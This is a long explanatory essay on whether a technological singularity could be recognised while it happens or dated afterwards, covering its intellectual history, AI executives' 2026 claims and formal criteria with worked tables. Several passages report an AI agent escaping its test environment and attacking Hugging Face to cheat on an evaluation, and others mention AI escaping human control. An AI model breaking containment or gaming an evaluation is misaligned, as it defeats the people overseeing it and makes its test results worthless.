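# Recognising a technological singularity: whether it can be identified while it happens, and how one would know afterwards

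## What a singularity is, and who says one has begun

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological progress becomes so fast that earlier ways of predicting human affairs fail. Most accounts give artificial intelligence (AI) as the cause, because once machines design better machines, each generation comes sooner than the one before. The idea dates from the 1950s and for decades was discussed mainly in science fiction and by a small group of futurists. During 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that a singularity had begun or was close. Other researchers replied that it had not begun, and some added that nobody had defined the word well enough to tell.

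### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have used the word "singularity" for technology. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about ever faster technical change, which seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity", a point in history after which life as people knew it could not go on. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quotes the recollection and remarks that von Neumann apparently meant ordinary progress, not progress driven by a superhuman mind.

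The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of superhuman machines in 1965, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

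Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made the term popular with a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He described four possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. As signs of its approach, he expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas to become commonplace ever sooner. If no singularity was coming, he expected computer hardware to improve more slowly from the early 2000s, because nobody would have managed to automate the design work. He thought a singularity would probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution and might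 surprise even the researchers who set it off.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted human-level AI in about 2029 and the singularity in about 2045. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that he expected people to have merged with their computers by then through nanotechnology and brain implants, which neither Good nor von Neumann had proposed.

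### Three senses of the word

People who argue about whether a singularity has begun often use the word in different senses. In Good's sense, a singularity is runaway machine intelligence. This is a claim about a mechanism, and to check it one would examine AI research to see whether AI is producing better AI at a rising speed.

In a second sense, a singularity is a limit to prediction. Vinge called it a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The comparison is with physics, where a singularity is a place where gravity becomes so strong that the equations for space and time stop making sense; the essay *Is This the Singularity?* likens it to dividing by zero. Used this way, the word describes what somebody knows, so whether a singularity has begun can depend on who is forecasting and what they are forecasting. An AI researcher with access to unreleased models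 may see further ahead than a finance ministry.

In the mathematical sense, a singularity is the finite date at which a growth curve reaches infinity. Whether a curve has one depends on how its growth rate changes.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, like savings at fixed interest. If x is the size of whatever is growing, its rate of change is kx, where k is a constant. Every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size. In the simplest case, the rate of change is kx², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the table, both kinds of growth start at size 1 and take twelve months to double for the first time.

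| Size reached | Exponential growth: months elapsed | Hyperbolic growth: months elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 8 | 36 | 21 |
| 16 | 48 | 22.5 |
| 32 | 60 | 23.25 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 23.98 |
| Infinity | never | 24 |

The hyperbolic doublings take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total stays below 24 months however many there are. Nothing in the world becomes infinite, so any real process on this path has to leave it before month 24. An exponential curve, however steep, stays finite at every date. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Taken literally, that phrase describes growth without a singularity in the mathematical sense.

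An event can be a singularity in one of the three senses but not in another. AI could improve AI very quickly for some years while forecasts of births, harvests and electricity demand stayed accurate. Forecasts could also fail because of a war unrelated to computers.

### Self-improvement and takeoff

Good's mechanism is now usually called recursive self-improvement, which means AI doing the work of improving its successors. It is partial until people no longer direct the work, when it becomes full. Axios reported in August 2026 that the industry had not reached full self-improvement, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Partial self-improvement is already routine. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said in October that the company's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in its first four years. But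 Good's argument depends on the AI getting better, and more code does not mean proportionally better AI.

Takeoff is the period between AI that noticeably speeds up progress and AI that far exceeds people. Researchers have long disagreed about how much time it would take. Vinge pointed to a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is at the other end. He wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that takeoff had started. Fortune (2025) placed him in the slow, or at least "slowish", camp and noted that he was not yet describing completely automated self-improvement.

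How easily a takeoff can be recognised depends a good deal on how long it lasts. A takeoff of a few days would be hard to miss but would leave almost no time to respond. A ten-year takeoff would leave time, but it may contain no single event that everyone accepts as the start. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, draws a similar contrast between Kurzweil's unmistakable break and Altman's version, in which the change begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. On Altman's view, almost any new ability could count as a further sign, so his claim is easy to support and hard to test.

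### The claims of 2026

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla and has a large stake in AI, said in January that "we have entered the singularity". He repeated the claim in late July, saying "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, his evidence was a series of cases in which AI systems exceeded their supposed limits by solving open problems in mathematics and hacking outside systems. In the best-known hacking case, an agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) running on two OpenAI models escaped its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

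"We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July. "This is the moment." His reasons, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports them, are mostly personal. Ten years earlier, he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to live to see it, and now he was thinking about what would come after.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chairman, had been more careful when he closed Google's developer conference on 19 May with the words "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He gave his reasons a few hours later in an interview with Albergotti (2026), *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*: agents and automated coding were starting to work, and parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. At Stanford the same week, in the transcript that McDowell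 (2026) introduces, he used "singularity" for the era around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, which he expects in about 2030, give or take a year. That is a lower bar than Good's or Vinge's. He also predicted that ten years from now, "we'll realize that we were standing in the foothills of the singularity now".

Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st". Their evidence came from their own business. Kahn reports that the number of companies incorporating through a Stripe service had more than doubled since January, and that new sign-ups had risen by 50 per cent in a year. Those figures suggest a boom in new firms, which is very different from anything Good or Vinge described.

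Clark made the fullest case in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, the text of which is in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity, after Vinge, as AI raising the pace of all science and technology until people struggle to keep up, and said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun. He cited AI solutions to long-standing problems such as the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, along with viruses that researchers had designed with AI and laboratory equipment that AI could operate remotely. His definition could be checked, because it concerns the speed of science. His examples establish that AI can now do frontier research, but they don't show how much faster science as a whole is moving.

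A month later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked it out with the company's model Claude. Two days later Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*). The same day Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, said only that superintelligence was coming soon. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". By 27 November VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) had concluded that this was no "post-human Singularity", because people still set the research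 agenda, but that "the threshold has clearly been crossed".

### The sceptics' replies

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded within days of Altman's podcast with *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that none of the executives had defined the term, which is fair to Altman and Musk but less so to Hassabis. Marcus then tried several definitions. He argued that technology had not escaped human control, since people could still switch it off, and that nobody had merged with a computer. To test whether AI had become Good's ultraintelligent machine, he used ten tasks from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. By his count, AI could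 do two at most. He doubted there would ever be one "magic moment", ruled it out for this decade, and thought Hassabis's word "foothills" was safer.

That count dates from July. After the Riemann proof, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "genuinely amazing" but did not change his conclusion. He pointed out that an exceptional mathematician had guided the model for months, which would have been unnecessary if AGI had arrived. This is a good answer to Musk but a much weaker one to Clark, whose definition depends only on whether research is going faster. One mathematician and a machine had solved, within months, a problem that had been open since 1859.

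Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disputed the claim on different grounds in a reply to Musk, which NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) prints in full. He pointed out that there are still no cars that can drive themselves everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and no robots with the abilities of an eight-year-old. Good's definition requires a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but his mechanism requires only that it surpass them at designing better machines, and an AI could excel at that without being able to drive. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) addresses the mechanism more directly, arguing that AI cannot yet learn as it goes along or make itself smarter.

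The sceptics have the stronger argument about the hacking incidents. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the Hugging Face affair was "incompetence on both sides". Engineers isolate software from networks all the time, he said, and OpenAI had not done it properly. Marcus made the same point about firewalls. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models had been carrying out a task set by people and had no goals of their own or means of sustaining themselves. Even a mediocre program can escape from a badly isolated system, so an escape is poor evidence of superintelligence, though it may still be good evidence of danger.

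Crowcroft partly conceded the point about self-improvement. He said the stage at which AI improves mainly by writing and optimising its own code is "certainly a thing slowly arriving". He did not think this remarkable, because people have used tools to make better tools since they worked flint, and programmers have done so since the first compilers, the programs that turn human-readable code into machine instructions. The comparison shows that AI-written code is not enough to prove an explosion, since decades of better compilers never caused one. But compilers play no part in deciding what to try next. People can measure how much of that part of research AI has taken over and how this has affected the pace.

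Marcus and Crowcroft also attribute the executives' claims to hype. Hassabis himself told his Stanford audience that some of his peers were far too certain, and that the public might be detecting ulterior motives such as raising money. These criticisms are a reason to give the announcements less weight as testimony, but they don't affect the mathematics, which other people can check.

### Recognising in time and dating afterwards

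The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether people can recognise a singularity early enough to act, for instance by slowing the research, changing a law or preparing for lost jobs. The second is whether historians or economists could later agree on when it began.

Recognising a singularity while it happens and dating it afterwards call for different evidence. Whoever has to act during the change cannot wait for complete figures and must accept some risk of a false alarm. Somebody dating it afterwards can wait for revised statistics and for temporary booms to fade, but needs a rule for choosing one starting point on what may be a smooth curve. The Collisons were already dating it in hindsight when they picked 1 January some seven months later. Hassabis left the dating to people ten years from now, and in the same conversation warned that society does not have long to prepare.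 The neuroscientist Anil Seth, of the University of Sussex, told Live Science that a singularity can be identified only in hindsight. If he is right, governments and companies will have to decide what to do before anyone can say whether one has begun.

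## Deciding what would count

A government or company that must act on incomplete evidence can at least decide in advance what evidence it is waiting for. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and economists have proposed several criteria it could use, based on what machines can do, how well people can forecast, or how fast the world economy grows. A useful criterion must specify something people can observe, and it must be met while there is still time to respond. A poor criterion may be met when no singularity is happening, or remain unmet during one.

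### A machine that surpasses people at everything

I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine is the oldest of these criteria. An AI would meet it only by far surpassing the best person at every intellectual activity, so a single exception would be enough to show that it had not. The developers could look for exceptions before releasing the model, and any member of the public with access could do so afterwards.

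The word "all" means this criterion would be met late. A machine that excelled at design but wrote poor novels could set off an intelligence explosion without meeting it. AI abilities are uneven in this way. Anil Seth told Live Science that current systems are very good at coding or mathematical proofs but much weaker at commonsense reasoning, and that a singularity "has got to be good at everything and change everything". His standard is stricter than Good's because it also requires the world to change. On either standard, the date depends on whichever ability AI gains last, which may have nothing to do with AI research.

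Good's machine could also exist without a singularity. He predicted that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his definition of the machine doesn't require one. The machine's designs might need new chip factories that take years to build, or its owners might forbid it to work on a successor.

### The share of mental work that AI can do

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, uses two thresholds instead of one all-or-nothing test. He measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to when it could automate 100 per cent. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020, so if the world paid ten times as much for accountancy as for translation that year, automating accountancy counts for ten times as much. The fixed year matters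 because automation makes work cheaper. If the weights used each year's prices, automated tasks would shrink as a share of the total.

Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, explains that AI at the upper point does every cognitive task as well as a human professional, though many separate systems may share the work. To estimate the interval, he asked how much more "effective compute" developers would need to get from the lower point to the upper one. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with the quality of the algorithms. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, puts the resulting interval at about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. He compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

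Davidson's scale measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it for that, so employment figures cannot show where the world stands on it. Somebody would have to list the tasks, price them and test AI on a fair sample. The lower point could give early warning, but progress might stall at 30 per cent, and nobody can know how long the interval will be until AI reaches the upper point. The scale could also miss an explosion in its early stages, because AI research made up a tiny part of the world's paid mental work in 2020, and AI could take over all of it and barely change the total.

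### Crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom looked for the decisive point inside AI research itself. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he called it crossover, the point beyond which a system's improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" and no longer by other people's work on it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out the simple model behind the idea:

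rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Crossover is the point at which most of the effort starts to come from the system rather than from people. After that, each improvement also adds to the effort available for the next.

Crossover does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose that a system past crossover supplies all the effort to improve itself, in proportion to its intelligence, x. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, at a rate of kx. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system improves by the same amount each year. Hyperbolic growth, at a rate of kx², would require recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. Bostrom thought that recalcitrance would probably fall and that a takeoff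 lasting between minutes and years was likely. The guide's author was not persuaded, partly because nothing in the chapter shows that crossover is close to human-level AI.

The guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. Its employees spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, so they save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products organised everything its employees did, the same 10 per cent gain might make them almost 10 per cent more productive, and the feedback would be noticeable.

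The calculation is harder for an AI company, because the work needs both people and AI. The work would slow down without the AI and might stop without the people, so the two contributions don't add up to 100 per cent. "Mainly" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a measure. Counting lines of code would put the crossover at one date, and counting decisions about what to research would put it much later. Only the companies, and any outsiders they give access to, have the records to calculate either date.

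Even with the records, there may be no clear date. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a September 2026 paper by researchers in China that grades self-improving AI on five levels, from people leading development to the AI improving its own methods of improvement. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, pointed out that the paper describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model built by people. The change could also be well under way before crossover if AI made human researchers several times as productive while they still did most of the work.

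### When forecasts stop working

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate technology carefully, were the first to run into the limit to prediction, which they felt as "an opaque wall across the future". His one rough measurement was that ideas that once took decades to spread through the culture seemed to take about eighteen months by 1993, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age.

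Testing this requires forecasts written down beforehand, with dates and ranges. Suppose that each year a panel forecasts a hundred quantities a year ahead, such as unemployment, the price of electricity and the number of new drugs, and gives a range for each that it thinks is 80 per cent likely to contain the result. If the panel is well calibrated, about 80 of the results will fall inside the ranges. If the number drops to 60 the next year and 35 the year after, across many unrelated subjects, the panel's models have stopped working. Anyone with the records can do the count. The evidence comes a year late for one-year forecasts and ten years late for ten-year forecasts.

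A pandemic or a large war would also make the forecasts fail, so the panel would have to check that fast technical change was the cause. For Vinge, the cause had to be superhuman intelligence. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The test could also miss a singularity, because good forecasters adapt. A panel that had learned to expect AI to improve enormously every few months might stay well calibrated throughout one. To catch this, somebody would have to keep using old forecasting methods, unchanged since, say, 2020, and check whether they still worked.

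### A new mode of economic growth

The economist Robin Hanson looked for the change in economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Three modes of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, described the series well. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. He concluded that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, in which output would double in days.

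Hanson's criterion requires the doubling time of world output to fall to a small fraction of its present length and stay there for several doublings. An economy that grows at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. At a hundred times that speed, it would double in about twelve weeks. If the doubling time fell to ten days and the new growth mode lasted around eight doublings, as earlier modes did, it would be over in less than three months, and statistical offices might not publish their first figures for it until after it had ended.

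The prediction rests on only two earlier transitions, and they differed. Hanson found that farming replaced hunting, whereas industry worked alongside farming, which made the industrial revolution smoother. *A note on historical economic growth* treats his paper as the main attempt to ask whether a faster mode is possible, and quotes his condition that a new transition must resemble the old ones. Because growth within each mode is exponential, a new mode would not be a singularity in the mathematical sense. But output that doubled every few weeks would upset nearly every existing forecast of human affairs, whatever caused it. A false alarm could come only from bad statistics or from a brief rebound after a collapse.

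### Christiano's test, worked through

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that also uses world output but measures how abruptly growth speeds up. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before the first two-year doubling. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought very useful AI would arrive some years before AI able to double output in a year.

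Christiano uses "slow" to mean smooth, and a slow takeoff in his sense could be over within ten years. Bostrom used the same word for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that the term is confusing and that a smooth takeoff could well finish earlier than an abrupt one.

The following figures are invented. They show world output in three imaginary worlds, starting from 100.

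| Year | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| 2 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| 3 | 117 | 117 | 117 |
| 4 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 5 | 152 | 152 | 152 |
| 6 | 190 | 320 | 190 |
| 7 | 260 | 700 | 260 |
| 8 | 400 | 1,500 | 290 |
| 9 | 820 | 3,200 | 305 |

The three worlds are identical up to year 5. By then growth has reached 17 per cent a year, far faster than economists would expect, but output has not yet doubled, so Christiano's test cannot yet be applied.

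In World B, output rises from 152 to 320 in year 6, which is the first one-year doubling. The last four-year interval to finish before that jump ran from year 1 to year 5, when output rose from 104 to 152, a factor of only 1.46, so the takeoff is fast. Output also doubles between year 2 and year 6, but that interval doesn't count because it includes the jump.

In World A, output grows from 117 in year 3 to 260 in year 7, completing a four-year doubling. An observer then knows that any takeoff will count as slow, but not whether one will happen, because World C has had the same history. Growth in World C then falls back to 5 per cent, so the episode was a great boom. Output in World A doubles in year 9, from 400 to 820, and only then can anyone declare a slow takeoff. In both worlds that have a takeoff, observers cannot classify its speed until the one-year doubling is complete, by which time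 output is growing by more than 100 per cent a year.

The verdict also depends on how fast AI improves, not just how smoothly. A reply to the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace people completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output. With human output set at 1 unit, if AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 1 unit to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was close to zero and the total was about 1, so with a little human growth, a four-year doubling is completed just before the one-year doubling begins. If AI output grew tenfold every year instead, the total would first double in the year that AI output rose from 0.125 units to 1.25. AI would have added only about 12 per cent to the total over the previous four years, so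 under Christiano's test, this takeoff would count as fast, although AI output had grown at a steady rate throughout.

AI Impacts applied the same rule to estimates of past world output and found a possible precedent for an abrupt change between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC. Nobody kept economic records then, so the example shows little except that the rule can produce either a yes or a no.

A more serious objection is that the important events could happen before output changes. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* makes this objection to Christiano's test and to a related definition by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She calls AI transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if it were used wherever profitable. If an AI system escaped human control while growth was still 5 per cent a year, the economy might never double in a single year, and there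 might be nobody left to record it if it did. Other economic measures, including those the economist William Nordhaus proposed, may change sooner than total output, but the same objection applies to them.

### The criteria compared

The next table rates each criterion against the broad sense of a singularity, a period of technological progress too fast to predict. "During" means within that period.

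| Criterion | What would satisfy it | When it would fire | Who could observe it | Could it be met without a singularity? | Could it be missed during one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | AI far ahead of the best person at every mental task | Probably during, and late | Developers first, then anyone with access | Yes, if its successors are slow to build | Yes, if AI stays weak at a few tasks |
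| Failure of prediction (Vinge) | Old forecasting methods fail in many fields at once because of technology | During, later by the length of the forecasts | Anyone who keeps dated forecasts | Only if people misjudge the cause, as in a war | Yes, if forecasters keep updating their methods |
| Crossover (Bostrom) | AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do | Before or early | AI companies and those they admit | Yes, if further improvement gets harder | Yes, if people still do just over half the work |
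| Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling (Christiano) | Both doublings of world output, in either order | During, and late | Statistical offices and the public | Hardly, apart from a rebound after a disaster | Yes, if output lags or never doubles in a year |
| New growth mode (Hanson) | A far shorter doubling time that lasts for several doublings | During or after | Statistical offices and the public | Hardly, apart from bad statistics | Yes, if output does not record the change |
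| 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks (Davidson) | AI passes tests on tasks worth each share of 2020 value | 20 per cent: before. 100 per cent: during | Anyone able to test AI on a large catalogue of tasks | Yes, if firms adopt AI slowly | Yes, if AI research is automated first |

Crossover and Davidson's 20 per cent mark could be reached early enough to leave time for preparation, but either could be a false alarm. The two tests of world output are much less likely to be met by accident, but by the time they are met, most of the time for preparing has gone. A government that waits for them is in effect choosing to date the singularity afterwards, while one that acts on crossover needs access to the companies' records and must accept a substantial chance of being wrong.

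### Why human-level AI is a different matter

AGI, or human-level AI, and a singularity need separate tests, although people often treat them as the same thing. The ten tasks that Gary Marcus used against Altman and Musk show why. Marcus and Brundage published the list in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024 as the terms of a bet, and it is more specific than most definitions of AGI.

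They would expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks: following the plot of a new film, doing the same for a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without invented facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two require expert ability: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do: writing books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays that could win an Oscar, making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and converting proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

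If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it cannot, Brundage will give $20,000. A panel acceptable to both will judge whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, using $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work as a guide. Ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

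None of the tasks measures a rate of change. AI could pass all ten in 2027 and then improve slowly for decades, which would not be a singularity. It could also lose the bet by failing at films, novels, obituaries and screenplays while designing better AI at an increasing rate. The tasks are also a poor measure of how much AI adds to human research. Books, screenplays and discoveries count only if AI produces them "with little or no human involvement", so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for which Levent Alpöge guided Claude for months, would not qualify.

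### Whether any milestone marks the change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that reaching AGI would not mark a turning point. In their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they consider why people were already arguing about whether AGI had arrived, when something supposedly so momentous should be obvious. They argue that no level of ability produces sudden effects on the world, so if a company announced that it had built AGI, by whatever definition, businesses and policymakers would have no new reason to act. According to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre with which both men are affiliated, this is because the effects of AI depend on its long-term diffusion, or gradual spread through the economy.

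*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long chain of causes between an increase in AI's ability and its effect on society. On this view, developing AI does not produce benefits or risks until people deploy it. A hospital, for example, cannot rely on a new diagnostic model on the day it comes out. It has to test the model, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, and better software shortens only some of those steps.

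This is a strong argument against using Good's machine, the ten tasks or Davidson's upper point to date a singularity. It is a much weaker objection to Hanson's and Christiano's criteria, which depend only on how fast output doubles and so don't require agreement on what AGI is or when it arrived. If diffusion is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, output will grow too slowly to meet either criterion. Output that doubled in four years and then in one would show that they were wrong about diffusion, even if there was never a particular day on which AI became general.

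Crossover is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a company that uses AI to develop AI can put a new model to work on research the day it is ready, without waiting for hospitals, regulators or the public. Few steps then separate a new ability from its effect, at least its effect on AI itself. Some risks also arise before release. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, for example, was still being evaluated. They could reply that running a model inside a company is already a form of deployment. But then deployment can begin long before the public sees the model, and slow adoption elsewhere gives people outside the company much less warning.

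## Whether someone inside the change could tell

A criterion written in advance helps only if people living through the change can apply it. Anil Seth thinks they would recognise a singularity only in hindsight, and other writers have reached similar conclusions by considering how people behave in groups or get used to new machines. Some of these arguments imply that nobody could tell a singularity was happening, others only that people would fail to agree on whether it was.

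### The view from an exponential curve

Seth told Live Science that from anywhere on an exponential curve, things "always look impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". Feeling that a critical point has arrived is therefore no evidence that it has. Seth uses the same argument in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* to explain why people keep thinking they are on the verge of a great transition, such as the creation of conscious machines.

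The mathematics is short. Suppose that something has size x(t) = Ae^(kt) at time t, where A is its starting size and k its growth rate. After a further time s, its size is

x(t + s) = Ae^(k(t + s)) = e^(ks) × x(t)

The multiplier e^(ks) depends on how far ahead one looks, not on the starting date. If AI doubled in ability every year, then at any date it would be 32 times as able as it was five years earlier and one thirty-second as able as it would be five years later. A curve drawn with the present level set at 1 would therefore look the same in 2026 as in 2050.

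Seth also writes that every point on an exponential curve is an inflection point. He is right that no point on the curve is special, but he uses the term loosely. An inflection point is where a curve starts bending the other way, and an exponential curve has none.

Altman (2025) reassures readers in *The Gentle Singularity* that living through the change will probably feel manageable, because progress is one smooth curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He also announces in the essay that the takeoff has started, but a smooth exponential has no point at which a takeoff could start.

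The argument also applies to people looking back, which is more than Seth wants to show. If an exponential curve has no turning point, a historian with complete records cannot find one either. Hindsight helps only because the historian knows whether growth later sped up, continued or levelled off.

### What an insider could measure

Seth's argument is a good reason to distrust an impression of steepness, but an observer can still compare AI with the many things that aren't growing. All points on the curve look alike only if the observer rescales everything else along with AI. Suppose that AI does 1 per cent of the work of AI research and that its share doubles every year. After six years it does 64 per cent, and the share cannot double again because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Anyone able to measure the share would therefore know roughly how far the change had gone. Human abilities also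 provide fixed points of comparison.

It also fails if growth is hyperbolic. Hyperbolic growth follows x(t) = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The slope is C/(T − t)², so the growth rate (slope divided by size) is 1/(T − t), which rises as t approaches T. The size doubles each time the remaining time halves, so the next doubling takes (T − t)/2. The following table shows what someone would observe on the 24-month hyperbolic path described earlier.

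| Month | Growth rate per month | Length of last doubling | Length of next doubling | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 24 months | 12 months | 24 |
| 12 | 8.3% | 12 months | 6 months | 12 |
| 18 | 16.7% | 6 months | 3 months | 6 |
| 21 | 33.3% | 3 months | 1.5 months | 3 |

An insider with good records could therefore see the doublings shorten before the end. On a perfect hyperbola, the time left always equals the length of the doubling that has just finished, so somebody who noticed the pattern just after a two-year doubling would have two years' warning. Real measurements contain errors, so it takes more than two or three doublings to be sure of the pattern, and each extra one uses half of the remaining time.

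The observer also needs to measure progress against calendar time. If an AI company plotted progress only by model generation, and each generation was twice as good as the last, its chart would show steady doubling even if the generations were coming out closer and closer together.

### A surprising cause and an obvious result

Two of Vernor Vinge's statements about recognising the singularity seem to contradict each other. In 1993 he thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. In 2011 he told an interviewer that the singularity would be so spectacular that there "wouldn't be any question", according to The Kurzweil Library's *When the Singularity happens, it will be ‘very obvious’* (2011).

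The statements are consistent, because the first is about the cause and the second about the result. Vinge described a case in which both would be true in a 2008 essay that Gizmodo quotes. One of the researchers' experiments "finally gets things right", and the result transforms the world within hours. The researchers would be surprised, but by the end of the day nobody would doubt that the change had happened. People would therefore recognise the singularity during the event, contrary to Seth, but too late to prepare for it.

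Vinge also gave the 2011 interviewer some signs to look for. One was real-world events that no human could explain. Another was meeting people who said the singularity had happened and who could demonstrably outperform you at everything. He joked that if it had not happened by 2070, there would still be believers saying, "It happened and you never noticed it!"

In another interview, *Time Will Tell*, Marshall seriously asked Vinge whether the singularity might have happened last Tuesday without people noticing, just as ants have not noticed human civilisation. Vinge replied that even if the ant comparison was a good one, there would very likely be physical effects and technical breakthroughs that no ordinary person understood. He conceded that a singularity involving only AI might be harder to perceive if the AIs wanted to hide it from people, though he saw no strong reason why they would.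 If people instead became superintelligent through links with computers, he said, you might wake up one morning with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that seemed as obvious as balancing a cheque book.

By Vinge's standard, the disputes in 2026 over whether a singularity has begun are evidence against Musk's and Altman's claims that it has, since nobody would argue about an event as spectacular as the one he described. But this standard works only for a fast takeoff. Vinge told Marshall that a slower one was also plausible, perhaps through the internet and its users, and it is much less clear that such a change would be obvious to the people living through it.

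### A singularity that is already over

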